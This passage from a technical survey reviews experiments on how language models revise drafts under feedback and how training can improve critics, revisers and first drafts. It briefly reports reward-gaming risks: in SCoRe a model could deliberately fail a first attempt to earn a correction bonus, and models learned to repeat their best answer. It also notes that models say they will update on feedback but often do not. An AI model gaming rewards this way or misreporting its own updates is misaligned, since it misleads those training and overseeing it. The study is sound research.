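| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

Claude fixed the largest share of wrong answers on HotpotQA, yet the score would barely move, because there were so few wrong answers to fix. (The calculation is approximate. The answers came from several models, and Claude may treat its own differently.)

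The large gain on GPQA should also be treated with caution, because the average first score across all the models was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the test's usual four options. Some first answers probably failed because the grader couldn't parse them, and a revision could fix that without improving the reasoning.

### Whether reasoning models changed the picture

Tie and colleagues found that extra correction steps did little for most reasoning models and made them slower. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a general model that learned partly from R1's reasoning, whose scores barely changed on most tests. The exception, QwQ-32B, improved on most tests, but some of its initial scores were very low, such as 19.9% on a programming test.

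They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a later round to correct. That is plausible, but CorrectBench doesn't test it. High first scores alone could produce the same pattern, as the HotpotQA figures for Claude show. The benchmark covers question answering, mathematics and code, but not instructions with several requirements.

Checking during reasoning differs from revising a finished answer. Given the phone instruction, a reasoning model can write a trial description, count 23 words, cut three and count again before the user sees anything. The first draft's score already includes these repairs. A later prompt to "check your draft" can help only with the violations the model missed, and it is likely to miss them again. So if revision doesn't raise the score, that doesn't show that a reasoning model can't find its own violations, because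 it may have already found the ones it could before giving its first draft.

This would explain why feedback narrowed the gap between reasoning models and other models on Meeseeks. But extended thinking also gives a model time to plan, so better first drafts don't prove that it checks its work better.

Revision can also do harm, as it did when o3-mini and R1 revised their answers after a Self-TICK critique. Both models can reason at length, but they still made needless changes, at least on puzzles and mathematics.

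To separate the two kinds of checking, an experiment would need one model to judge and revise the same drafts with its reasoning switched on and then off. It would also need a condition that uses the same number of tokens on a longer first attempt. If the longer first attempt did as well as the revision, the improvement would come from additional thinking, not from reviewing a finished text. None of the experiments here makes that comparison on instructions with several requirements.

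## Why revisions fail when the feedback is correct

In the *NLPG* experiment, Qwen3-8B repaired fewer than one in ten failed responses. Bad feedback could explain part of this low rate, because more than a fifth of the audited diagnoses identified the wrong requirement. To study revision by itself, researchers have to supply feedback that is always correct and complete and examine the failures that remain.

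*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, from September 2026, sets up these conditions for 19 models. Programs check each draft and report every remaining violation, and the model gets up to eight revisions. The loop stops at the first draft that meets every requirement. There are 480 tasks in each of three families:

- Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and list three to five words or phrases that the text must contain.
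- Lexical tasks require given words to appear somewhere in the text, at given positions or at the ends of sentences, often with a word or sentence count as well.
- Compositional tasks combine a sentence count with either banned words or limits on the length of each sentence.

For every lexical and compositional task there is a human-written text that passes all the checks, so impossible requirements can't explain the failures there.

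### Results for 19 models

The table shows how often seven of the models met every requirement in the initial draft and by the end of the loop.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
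| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

The average across all 19 models was 55.5%, so correct and complete feedback doesn't guarantee success. This is the paper's conclusion, and it holds for most of the models. But Claude Opus 5 failed only about 1% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.2%, and stronger models have come out since. The best models meet nearly all requirements of this kind once a program reports the violations.

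GPT-5.6 Sol's results differ from earlier ones. GPT-4 made little use of exact counts in COLLIE, and the models in Meeseeks still did poorly on word counts in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts were also nearly always the wrong length or missing a phrase, but it had satisfied 63.0% of the exact-length tasks after two revisions and 96.0% after four.

The main results don't compare revision with fresh attempts, but first-draft success rates limit how well fresh attempts could do. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts succeeded 5.2% of the time. At that rate, at least one of nine independent drafts would succeed on at most 1 − 0.948⁹, or 38%, of tasks. (As in the Meeseeks calculation, the figure is highest when all tasks are equally hard.) The revision loop reached 99.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 27%, and the loop reached 79.4%. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain the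 gains on exact length. The same argument doesn't work for lexical tasks, where nine fresh drafts from Llama could succeed on up to 97%, far more than the 50.8% it reached by revising.

A text can also pass the checks without being good. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on exact length would fall from 88.1% to 42.1% if a text also had to show no increase in contradictions between neighbouring sentences, as measured by an automatic classifier. This condition is strict, since even a tiny increase counts, but the drop suggests that some models reach the word count by making the text less coherent.

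### The same draft with different revisers

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* compared Llama 3.1 8B with three models of similar or somewhat larger size on 240 exact-length tasks. All four models were given the same drafts so that the comparison would separate skill at revising from skill at writing.

| Writer of the draft | Llama 3.1 8B revises | The other model revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.2% | Qwen3 14B: 17.1% |
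| Llama | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8% |
| Llama | 76.2% | GLM-4 9B: 12.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B: 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B: 8.3% |

Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 points, even though both revisers started from the same text and received reports from the same checker. Revision ability evidently varies considerably among seemingly comparable models, and it doesn't consistently increase with size. In the main results, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than the 70B version and well above Qwen3 32B.

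Some of Llama's lead may depend on formatting, because each model kept its own chat format. In a separate comparison that used a plain-text format, Llama's final success on exact length fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. On 60 tasks, one alternative layout of the report also lowered Llama's success, from 83.3% to 65.0%, although Llama still did better than Gemma and Qwen3 14B with every layout.

### Requested and actual changes

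Word counts let us compare the requested change directly with the change the model makes. If a draft has 23 words and needs 20, the requested change is −3. A model that cuts one word has moved toward the target but not far enough, while one that cuts eight ends up further from the target than it began.

The researchers took 72 fixed texts and varied only the target, so that the report asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. For each of ten models, they plotted the median actual change against the requested change, using 24 of the texts to draw the curve and the other 48 to check it. The curves were similar on both sets, so they reflect consistent model behavior rather than the particular texts used.

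The models made different errors when asked to change a text's length. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening one. Gemma 2 9B's median edits were fairly close to the requested size, but it satisfied only 29.6% of exact-length tasks in the main experiment, where missing the target by even one word counts as a failure.

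The contrast between two 8B models is the most informative:

| Model | Right direction | Larger error | Same word count | Exact-length tasks satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% | 9.6% |

The first three columns can overlap or leave cases out, since an edit in the right direction can overshoot badly. Llama's edits made the error larger more often than Qwen's did, but Llama succeeded about eight times as often. Even an edit of the wrong size gives the next revision a new draft and a new measurement to use, while one that leaves the count unchanged produces the same feedback about length again.

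Qwen seems to encode the feedback even though it doesn't act on it. A simple classifier applied to Qwen3 8B's internal activations just before it began to write could tell whether the draft was too long or too short in 88.0% of cases, the same rate as for Llama. The information was therefore present in the model, but this doesn't show that the model used it when writing.

### Drafts that come back

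Most failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. This happened in 84.8% of the failures on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. In about half of the lexical failures and 71.2% of the compositional ones, the last three drafts were identical. Other runs alternated between drafts. In the phone example, a model might add "Order yours today." to get the last word right, delete it after learning that the text has three sentences, and then add it again.

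Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 95% lower for a run made up entirely of repeats than for one with none. The estimate adjusts for the size of the remaining error and several other differences, but it is still only an association. A model may repeat itself because it can't solve the task.

Switching to random sampling hardly changed the results in a test on 60 exact-length tasks. The locally run models otherwise always chose the most probable next token, which makes repeats more likely and could have explained some failed revisions. Averaged over three runs, Llama 3.1 8B's final success was 83.9% with sampling and 83.3% without it. With sampling, Gemma 2 9B gained about two points and Qwen3 14B lost five.

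The researchers then tested whether the earlier dialogue kept the models stuck. They took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with all the earlier drafts and reports in the prompt and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report.

| Exact-length runs | History kept | History removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 83 runs: final success | 10.8% | 21.7% |
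| GLM-4 9B, 120 runs: final success | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the history increased how often the next draft was new, by 42.2 points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM. It also made the edits more likely to go in the right direction. Final success rose much less, and the evidence for Llama's gain is borderline (p = 0.064). Old drafts seem to encourage repetition, but most models that avoid repetition still fail.

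On lexical and compositional tasks, removing the history could instead lower the rate of new drafts. Across nine combinations of model and task, the change ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 points. This is partly because, if the first revision merely repeats the initial draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and the model usually gives the same answer again. Excluding those cases changed Qwen3 14B's result on sentence-length tasks from a fall of 31.7 points to a rise of 13.0. Final success changed by less than seven points in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth included only 11 runs.

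### Models that keep their wrong answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar ceiling in *Feedback Friction*, which used problems with a single right answer. They tested five models, the strongest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, trivia, science and general knowledge. Two of the sets were artificial and consisted of five-digit multiplications, one in ordinary arithmetic and the other in an altered version that followed hexadecimal rules. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt.

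The feedback came in three levels. At the lowest, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. At the next, the model saw the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and wrote advice for its next attempt. At the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the advice from the same information. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback, so the model still had to work it out.

With GPT-4.1 mini's advice, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and 96.5% on the science questions in GPQA. It scored 26.7 and 10.6 points lower when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then every model levelled off. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On GPQA the gap was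 3 to 8 points, and on the altered multiplications no model exceeded 20%.

Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt without knowing any science. Yet Maverick's accuracy was about 86% after ten retries in which the feedback said only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues observed that models kept returning to one or two options, even though the prompt listed their earlier answers as wrong.

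When o4-mini classified the problems that the two Claude models never solved, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test and the model, to a failure to use good feedback, and up to 30.8% to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels on a sample. The first category is broad, however, because it covers models that ignore the advice but could also cover models that follow it and then make another mistake.

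The good feedback was not always clear, either. In one of the paper's illustrations of resistance, Llama 4 Scout says that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution and mentions Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback approves of the reference to Borlaug, criticises the focus on one crop, and advises looking for the cereal that came first. Scout answers wheat again and cites Borlaug's wheat, but the advice gave it little reason to choose another crop. A report that "the text has 23 words and needs 20" is unambiguous, so the failures in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* are better evidence of trouble with revision itself.

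Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for these failures. Neither the popularity of the people and places in a question nor the number of reasoning steps made a consistent difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few especially bad questions weren't the cause.

Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, the researchers drew 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped identical final answers, and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

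H = −the sum of P(i) × log P(i) over all groups of answers

Here P(i) is the estimated probability of group i. H is zero if all 50 answers agree and high if they scatter widely. Feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors at low entropy but 40% to 80% of them at the higher levels. Entropy explains this less well than it seems to, because the prompt for the 50 samples already included the feedback. Low entropy can simply mean that the model gives the same answer again, which is the behaviour that needs explaining.

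When asked, the models responded more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often failed to update it. Asking a reviser to confirm that it has understood a report therefore provides very little information.

### When a repair breaks something else

*Feedback Friction* sent only wrong answers back for revision, so the loop couldn't make a right answer wrong. The requirements in a checklist all apply to the same text, so fixing one can break another that was already met, as when adding "Order yours today." broke the sentence limit. If the reviser rewrites the whole draft, it could even break requirements unrelated to the fault.

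How much damage a revision does also depends on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them under the basic prompt and 100 when the prompt also contained helper material from another model. The starting programs, instructions and tests were the same both times.

The limit f/(f + b) from the section on testing comes from following the score through one revision. If s is the share of requirements met before it, the share met afterwards is:

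s′ = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)f

The first term counts the met requirements that survive, and the second counts the repairs. Setting s′ equal to s gives the limit, s* = f/(f + b), and subtracting s* from both sides shows how quickly the score gets there:

s′ − s* = (1 − f − b)(s − s*)

Suppose each revision repairs 60% of the violated requirements and breaks 5% of the met ones. The share of requirements met then approaches a limit of 0.6/0.65, or about 92%, and each revision removes 65% of the remaining distance to it. If a set of drafts starts with 60% of its requirements met, the share rises to 81%, 88% and 91% over three revisions. If it starts at 95%, the share falls to 93% after the first revision because it was above the limit.

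Even at a 92% satisfaction rate, most drafts can miss at least one requirement. If an instruction has ten requirements that are met independently, a draft at the 92.3% limit has about a 45% chance (0.923¹⁰) of meeting them all.

The calculation assumes that every requirement has the same two rates, that these rates stay constant from round to round, and that earlier rounds have no lasting effect. But in real loops, a run that has settled on one draft no longer fixes or breaks anything, and the violations that survive several rounds are likely to be the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) similarly proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction. If so, a fix rate measured on a weak model's drafts would be too high for a strong model's.

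The most important assumption is that the loop keeps revising drafts that are already right. If a perfect checker instead stops the loop at the first draft that meets all ten requirements, then with the same two rates, a draft that starts with two violations succeeds within eight revisions about 95% of the time. Any one revision may still break something, but only one draft has to meet all the requirements. This helps explain how the best models could approach 100% in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, where programs stopped each run at the first success. The lower figure applies when there is no reliable checker.

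Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, used the same two rates to study models that revise their answers without outside feedback. Their rule for when another round is worthwhile is the break-even condition from the section on testing, which holds whenever the score is below its limit. On two sets of mathematics problems and one of yes-or-no reasoning questions, o3-mini gained 3.4 points from revising, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and the other models lost accuracy. The models that avoided a loss all had break rates below 0.5%. At 95% accuracy, even a 0.5% break rate requires a 9.5% fix rate to offset it, and models that have to find their own errors often fall short of that.

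### Remedies and the evidence for them

Editing only the faulty passage is the most direct way to lower the break rate. Park's system does this for finished text, and *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does it while a model is still reasoning. When a program finds a false mathematical claim, it interrupts the model, discards everything after the faulty step and adds a sentence such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", followed by the two values that don't match. The model then continues from there, with the correct steps before the error unchanged. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

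Local editing works better for adding a missing address than for meeting a word count, because any edit can change the length of the whole text. No experiment described so far compares local edits with full rewrites on the same drafts and feedback, so the case for local edits rests mainly on the reasoning above.

An instruction to preserve what is already right has slightly better support. Liu and Meng added a prompt that made the model verify its answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Both prompts were tested on the same problems, so the change in wording caused the difference. But the gain was tiny, and they conclude that prompts can prevent damage while real improvement needs a higher fix rate, probably through training. Their test also involved preserving a single answer, not a list of requirements. *NLPG*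 reports a low break rate but includes no comparison without the preservation instruction, and prompt changes didn't stop Chen and colleagues' research agents from damaging their reports.

If a program can check the requirements, the system can enforce preservation instead of asking the model for it. It keeps the old draft whenever a revision violates a requirement that draft met. In the formula, this sets b to zero and raises the limit to 100%, provided that every violation has some chance of repair. However, some good revisions have to pass through a worse draft. A model that fixes the phone description's last word first and its length second might never get past the first step.

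Clearing the context takes almost no effort, and the experiments on repeated drafts give some reason to try it once a run is stuck. But 78% of Llama's cleared runs and 92% of GLM's still failed, so there is little reason to expect it to work. It can't help when the first revision repeats the draft and decoding is deterministic, because the model then gets the same prompt as before and produces the same output.

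Making answers more varied also does little by itself. Jiang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature by 0.15 each round and got almost no improvement, because the additional answers were mostly new wrong ones. They did better by drawing 25 answers each time and excluding any final answer the model had already given, though the models still fell short of the target. For an instruction with many requirements, the equivalent would be to reject any draft that matches an earlier one. A further step is to start again without the old draft, which beat repair for small coding models in Verma's experiments. Given the ceiling calculated above, it would be a poor choice for exact lengths, where fresh drafts almost never succeed.

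Changing which model revises the draft had a far larger measured effect than any change to the context or the sampling. GLM-4 9B completed 8.3% of its own exact-length drafts within eight revisions, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 85.4% of the same drafts. If a model has stopped responding to correct reports, passing the draft to another model is more promising than rewording the feedback.

Finally, a loop needs a rule for when to stop. With a reliable checker the rule is simple, and in the calculation for ten requirements it gives about 95% full success compared with 45%. But a fallible judge can be wrong about when to stop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models verifying their own answers couldn't reliably recognise the correct ones and ended up breaking them after several rounds. It also tried taking nine verdicts per round and continuing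 if any, most or all of them were negative. Requiring all nine to be negative protects good drafts best but lets more faults through.

Liu and Meng tested a method that stopped harmful revisions by asking about confidence, but the asking itself lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) report a better result for *CyberCorrect*, which matches its repair instructions to the type of error and stops when the answer has stabilised. It reached 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks, 6.2 points more than the best earlier method, and made 41% fewer harmful corrections. They built the test set themselves, and the accuracy gain combines the effects of the stopping rule and the tailored instructions.

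The repeated drafts show that a model can settle on an answer that is still wrong, so a revision loop should change its approach when a draft repeats and not take the repeat as a sign of success. Allowing more rounds seldom works. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. Ten of those came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had kept changing its drafts. Another 19 runs filled the model's context window before they finished.

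## Training on feedback about individual requirements

A revision loop can fix the shop's email, but the model that wrote it stays the same and may make the same mistake in the next one. Training on feedback changes the model's weights, so that the improvement carries over to other instructions. Researchers have three aims for this training, and achieving one doesn't show that the others have been achieved.

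| Aim | What the model receives in the test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| A better critic | an instruction, a draft and often a checklist | whether its verdicts are right |
| A better reviser | a draft, with feedback or a request to check it | how many faults it repairs and how many it adds |
| A better first draft | the instruction alone | requirements met without any revision |

### From verdicts to a reward

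Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each response. Wen and colleagues use the share of requirements that the response meets, as judged by their critic, IF-CRITIC.

They then train a second model to write better first drafts, mainly with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same instruction, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose four replies to the shop's customer meet six, five, five and four of the six requirements. Their rewards are 1, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, with an average of 0.83, so training favours the first reply and discourages the last. If only complete success counted, the last three would all score zero, and the model couldn't learn from the differences between them.

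The reward uses only IF-CRITIC's verdicts, so the model in training never receives the explanations, for instance that a reply has 108 words when the limit is 100. It gets one number for the whole reply, which doesn't show whether the apology or the length was at fault. Over many replies, the model can still learn what the high-scoring ones have in common.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,500 instructions, with each group containing 32 responses to one instruction. The table shows the results on CFBench, which covers many kinds of requirement, and SysBench, which tests whether a model follows its system prompt.

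| Model and source of reward | CFBench, requirements met | CFBench, full satisfaction | SysBench, full satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.79 | 0.46 | 35.7% |
| GRPO, Skywork reward model | 0.81 | 0.50 | 44.5% |
| GRPO, QwQ-32B as critic | 0.83 | 0.54 | 59.3% |
| GRPO, IF-CRITIC | 0.85 | 0.59 | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 0.84 | 0.55 | 66.4% |

After training with IF-CRITIC, the 7B model did slightly better than a model more than four times its size without this training. The same method raised Llama 3.1 8B's full satisfaction on CFBench from 0.32 to 0.50. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, was a less accurate critic than IF-CRITIC, and training with it produced a weaker writer while using three times the compute per step. This is good evidence that a better critic leads to better first drafts. Wen and colleagues didn't measure revision, so we don't know whether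 the trained model also makes better use of feedback.

### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

An earlier method also turns checklists into rewards, but weights the items. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. A large model wrote each checklist by reading several responses of varying quality and listing the ways a response could fail. It also gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

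Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote two responses to each instruction. A 72B judge model scored both on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check the item, they averaged its result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. They treated the response with the higher weighted average across the checklist as the better one. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one item and trained the model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Wen and colleagues also used to train their critic.

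| What chose the better response | IFEval, full satisfaction | FollowBench, full satisfaction | InFoBench, requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| The same judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| Checklist written from the instruction alone | 69.5% | 72.8% | 84.3% |
| Checklist written from sample responses | 72.6% | 75.3% | 84.1% |

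The second row is the most useful comparison because the judge, its prompt and the number of scores were nearly the same as in the full method, but there was no checklist. This training made the model worse on all three tests, so the full method's improvement came from judging separate requirements and not merely from having a 72B model as the teacher. On FollowBench, the gain was largest for instructions with five added requirements (54.4% to 61.8%). On IFEval, the gain was almost zero under the strict scoring in the table and 2.3 points under a looser scoring that ignores minor formatting.

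These gains are smaller than IF-CRITIC's 13 points on CFBench, but much of the difference may come from the training algorithm. With DPO instead of GRPO, IF-CRITIC's gain was only six points. DPO trained the model on pairs of responses it had written before training began, while GRPO trained it on new responses that were written and judged as the model improved.

### Training a model to revise

Two methods from 2024, now mostly of historical interest, trained revision itself. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, simulated the whole feedback session. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence in exactly four words, the last of them "first". A program scores the attempt and reports what is wrong, such as the number of words or the actual last word, and the model tries again. A training session lasts up to four attempts, and the reward is the highest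 score in the session:

r = max(s₁, s₂, …)

This suits a system that has a reliable checker and can return the best attempt. But the model isn't penalized for a revision that breaks something if an earlier attempt scored well, so the method, called CORGI, doesn't directly teach a model to preserve what is already right.

For comparison, Bezalel and colleagues trained other models on single attempts with no feedback text. In the test, every model got the same feedback. The Llama 3 8B models had up to 20 attempts, and the Llama 2 7B models had up to 10.

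| Model and test tasks | No training | Trained without feedback | CORGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, tasks used in training | 86.3% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3, new tasks | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2, new tasks | 55.4% | 52.4% | 58.5% |

(The first row averages five models, each trained on one task. The other rows show one model trained on all five.) CORGI's advantage grew over successive attempts. When one model learned all five tasks, its first attempts were no better than those of the model trained without feedback, and with Llama 2 they were worse. The training had therefore improved the model's ability to revise. Some of this ability carried over to new tasks, though Llama 3 gained only one point.

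Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied the harder case in which nothing outside the model identifies what is wrong. Before its second attempt, the model is told only that there might be an error. Rewarding correct answers at both attempts didn't work, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, that strategy receives as much reward as real correction.

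Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model is rewarded for a correct second answer, with a penalty for moving its first answers away from those of the original model. It can't simply improve the first answer, so it has to learn to change it. In the second stage both answers count, and the second earns a bonus. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

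The constant α is ideally larger than 1. The bonus is α if the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, −α if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and zero if correctness doesn't change. A wrong answer followed by a right one totals 1 + α, while two right answers total only 2, so a model credited with the whole total could get more reward by deliberately failing the first attempt. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first-attempt accuracy on the mathematics test was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

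Kumar and colleagues give repairs and breaks as shares of all problems. Dividing by the number of wrong and right first answers gives the fix and break rates:

| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer right | Second answer right | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating its own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
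| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

On math problems, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gain from revising rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and most of that increase (7.3 of 9.2 points) came from correcting more wrong answers.

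With SCoRe, revising solutions also improved results more than sampling additional ones. With a budget of 32 solutions per mathematics problem, sampling them all independently and taking the most common answer added 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each once added 10.5.

SCoRe rewards whole answers, but its bonus could instead be based on the change in the share of requirements met. A revision that fixes one requirement and breaks another would then earn no bonus, just like a revision that changes nothing. Separate reward terms for requirements fixed and requirements broken would avoid this.

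### Preference pairs from repaired drafts

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, use revision to produce training data for better first drafts. They observe that two independent responses differ in many irrelevant ways. If the instruction is to write a story that ends with a particular sentence, one response may retell Little Red Riding Hood and fail while another retells Hansel and Gretel and succeeds. A model trained on this pair may learn to prefer Hansel and Gretel. A repaired version of the failed story differs from the original mainly in the ending, which is the part the instruction specified.

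SPaR has an *actor* that writes and a *refiner* that judges and repairs. For the smaller models, both begin by imitating examples from a stronger one. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The actor writes several responses to each instruction.
2. The refiner judges each response several times, and a majority vote decides whether it follows the instruction.
3. The refiner writes several revisions of a failed response, judges them, and revises those in turn, until one passes. This branching process is a tree search.
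4. The actor trains with DPO to prefer the repaired response to the failed one.
5. The refiner trains on the successful repairs and on the judgments that agreed with the majority.

Cheng and colleagues measured all three aims. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Aim | Measure | After imitation | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | accuracy on LLMBar, a test of judges | 65.5% | 68.3% |
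| Reviser | successful repairs, judged by GPT-4o | 73.5% | 79.0% |
| Reviser | successful repairs, judged by the final refiner | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| First draft | full satisfaction on IFEval | 73.4% | 78.0% |

Before imitation, the original Llama model satisfied 70.6% of IFEval prompts. The first-draft result is the most reliable because programs graded it. The evidence for better repairs is weaker. GPT-4o's figures rest on 200 examples and went up, down and up again over the three rounds. The refiner's own figure is clearly inflated, because it had come to score its own repairs in particular too highly. GPT-4o scored the final refiner and GPT-4o-mini equally, at 79.0%, while the final refiner scored itself at 90.5% and GPT-4o-mini at 71.0%.

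A small experiment supports the argument about irrelevant differences. Cheng and colleagues trained models to write stories with a given first and last sentence. Training on pairs that kept the story the same improved accuracy, whereas training on pairs with different stories made the model worse than it was before training. Removing the refinement data from the full method lowered full satisfaction on IFEval by 2.6 points. Wen and colleagues applied the same principle in the paired critiques they used to train IF-CRITIC.

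### Putting the words of the feedback into the weights

In SPaR, the text of a judgment influences the repair, but the actor learns only from the two responses. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to learn the effect of the text itself. The model writes a draft, reads a critique and revises. Training then makes the model more likely to write the revision when it sees only the original instruction, so users benefit from feedback without having to give any.

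Let x be the instruction, y the draft, c the critique and y′ the revision. π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes y′ from the instruction alone, and π(y′ | x, y, c) is the probability after it has also read the draft and the critique. R is the reward, here 1 for a text that meets every requirement and 0 for any other. The goal is a high average reward for first drafts:

J = the average of R(y) over drafts y written from x alone

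The revisions come from a different distribution, since the model wrote them with help. To estimate J from them exactly, each one needs a correction:

J = the average of R(y′) × π(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x, y, c) over revisions

This formula is correct but impractical. The ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Nearly every revision then counts for almost nothing, and a few unusual ones dominate the estimate. Song and colleagues drop the ratio and accept some bias in return for stable training. The update to the weights becomes:

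update = the average of A(y′) × ∇ log π(y′ | x)

The second factor is the direction that makes the revision more likely as a first draft. The first, the *advantage*, determines how far to move and whether to move toward the revision or away from it:

A(y′) = R(y′) − b, where b is the average reward of the first drafts

Suppose the model writes eight phone descriptions and two of them meet all five requirements, so b is 0.25. After reading critiques, it revises all eight, and seven of the revisions pass. Each of those seven has an advantage of 0.75, so training makes the model more likely to write it as a first draft. The failed revision has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes the model less likely to write it.

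GRPO would normally set b to the average reward of the revisions themselves. If good critiques led to eight successful revisions, that average would be 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. With a 95% success rate, this would happen to about two-thirds of groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Setting b to the first drafts' average reward avoids the problem, and the update fades only when the first drafts already succeed.

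Song and colleagues also tried a second method, in which the model learns to predict the critique of its own draft. Llama 3.1 8B was the learner in both, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. These are the scores for first drafts:

| Test | No training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critique and revision | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
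| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, one training set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

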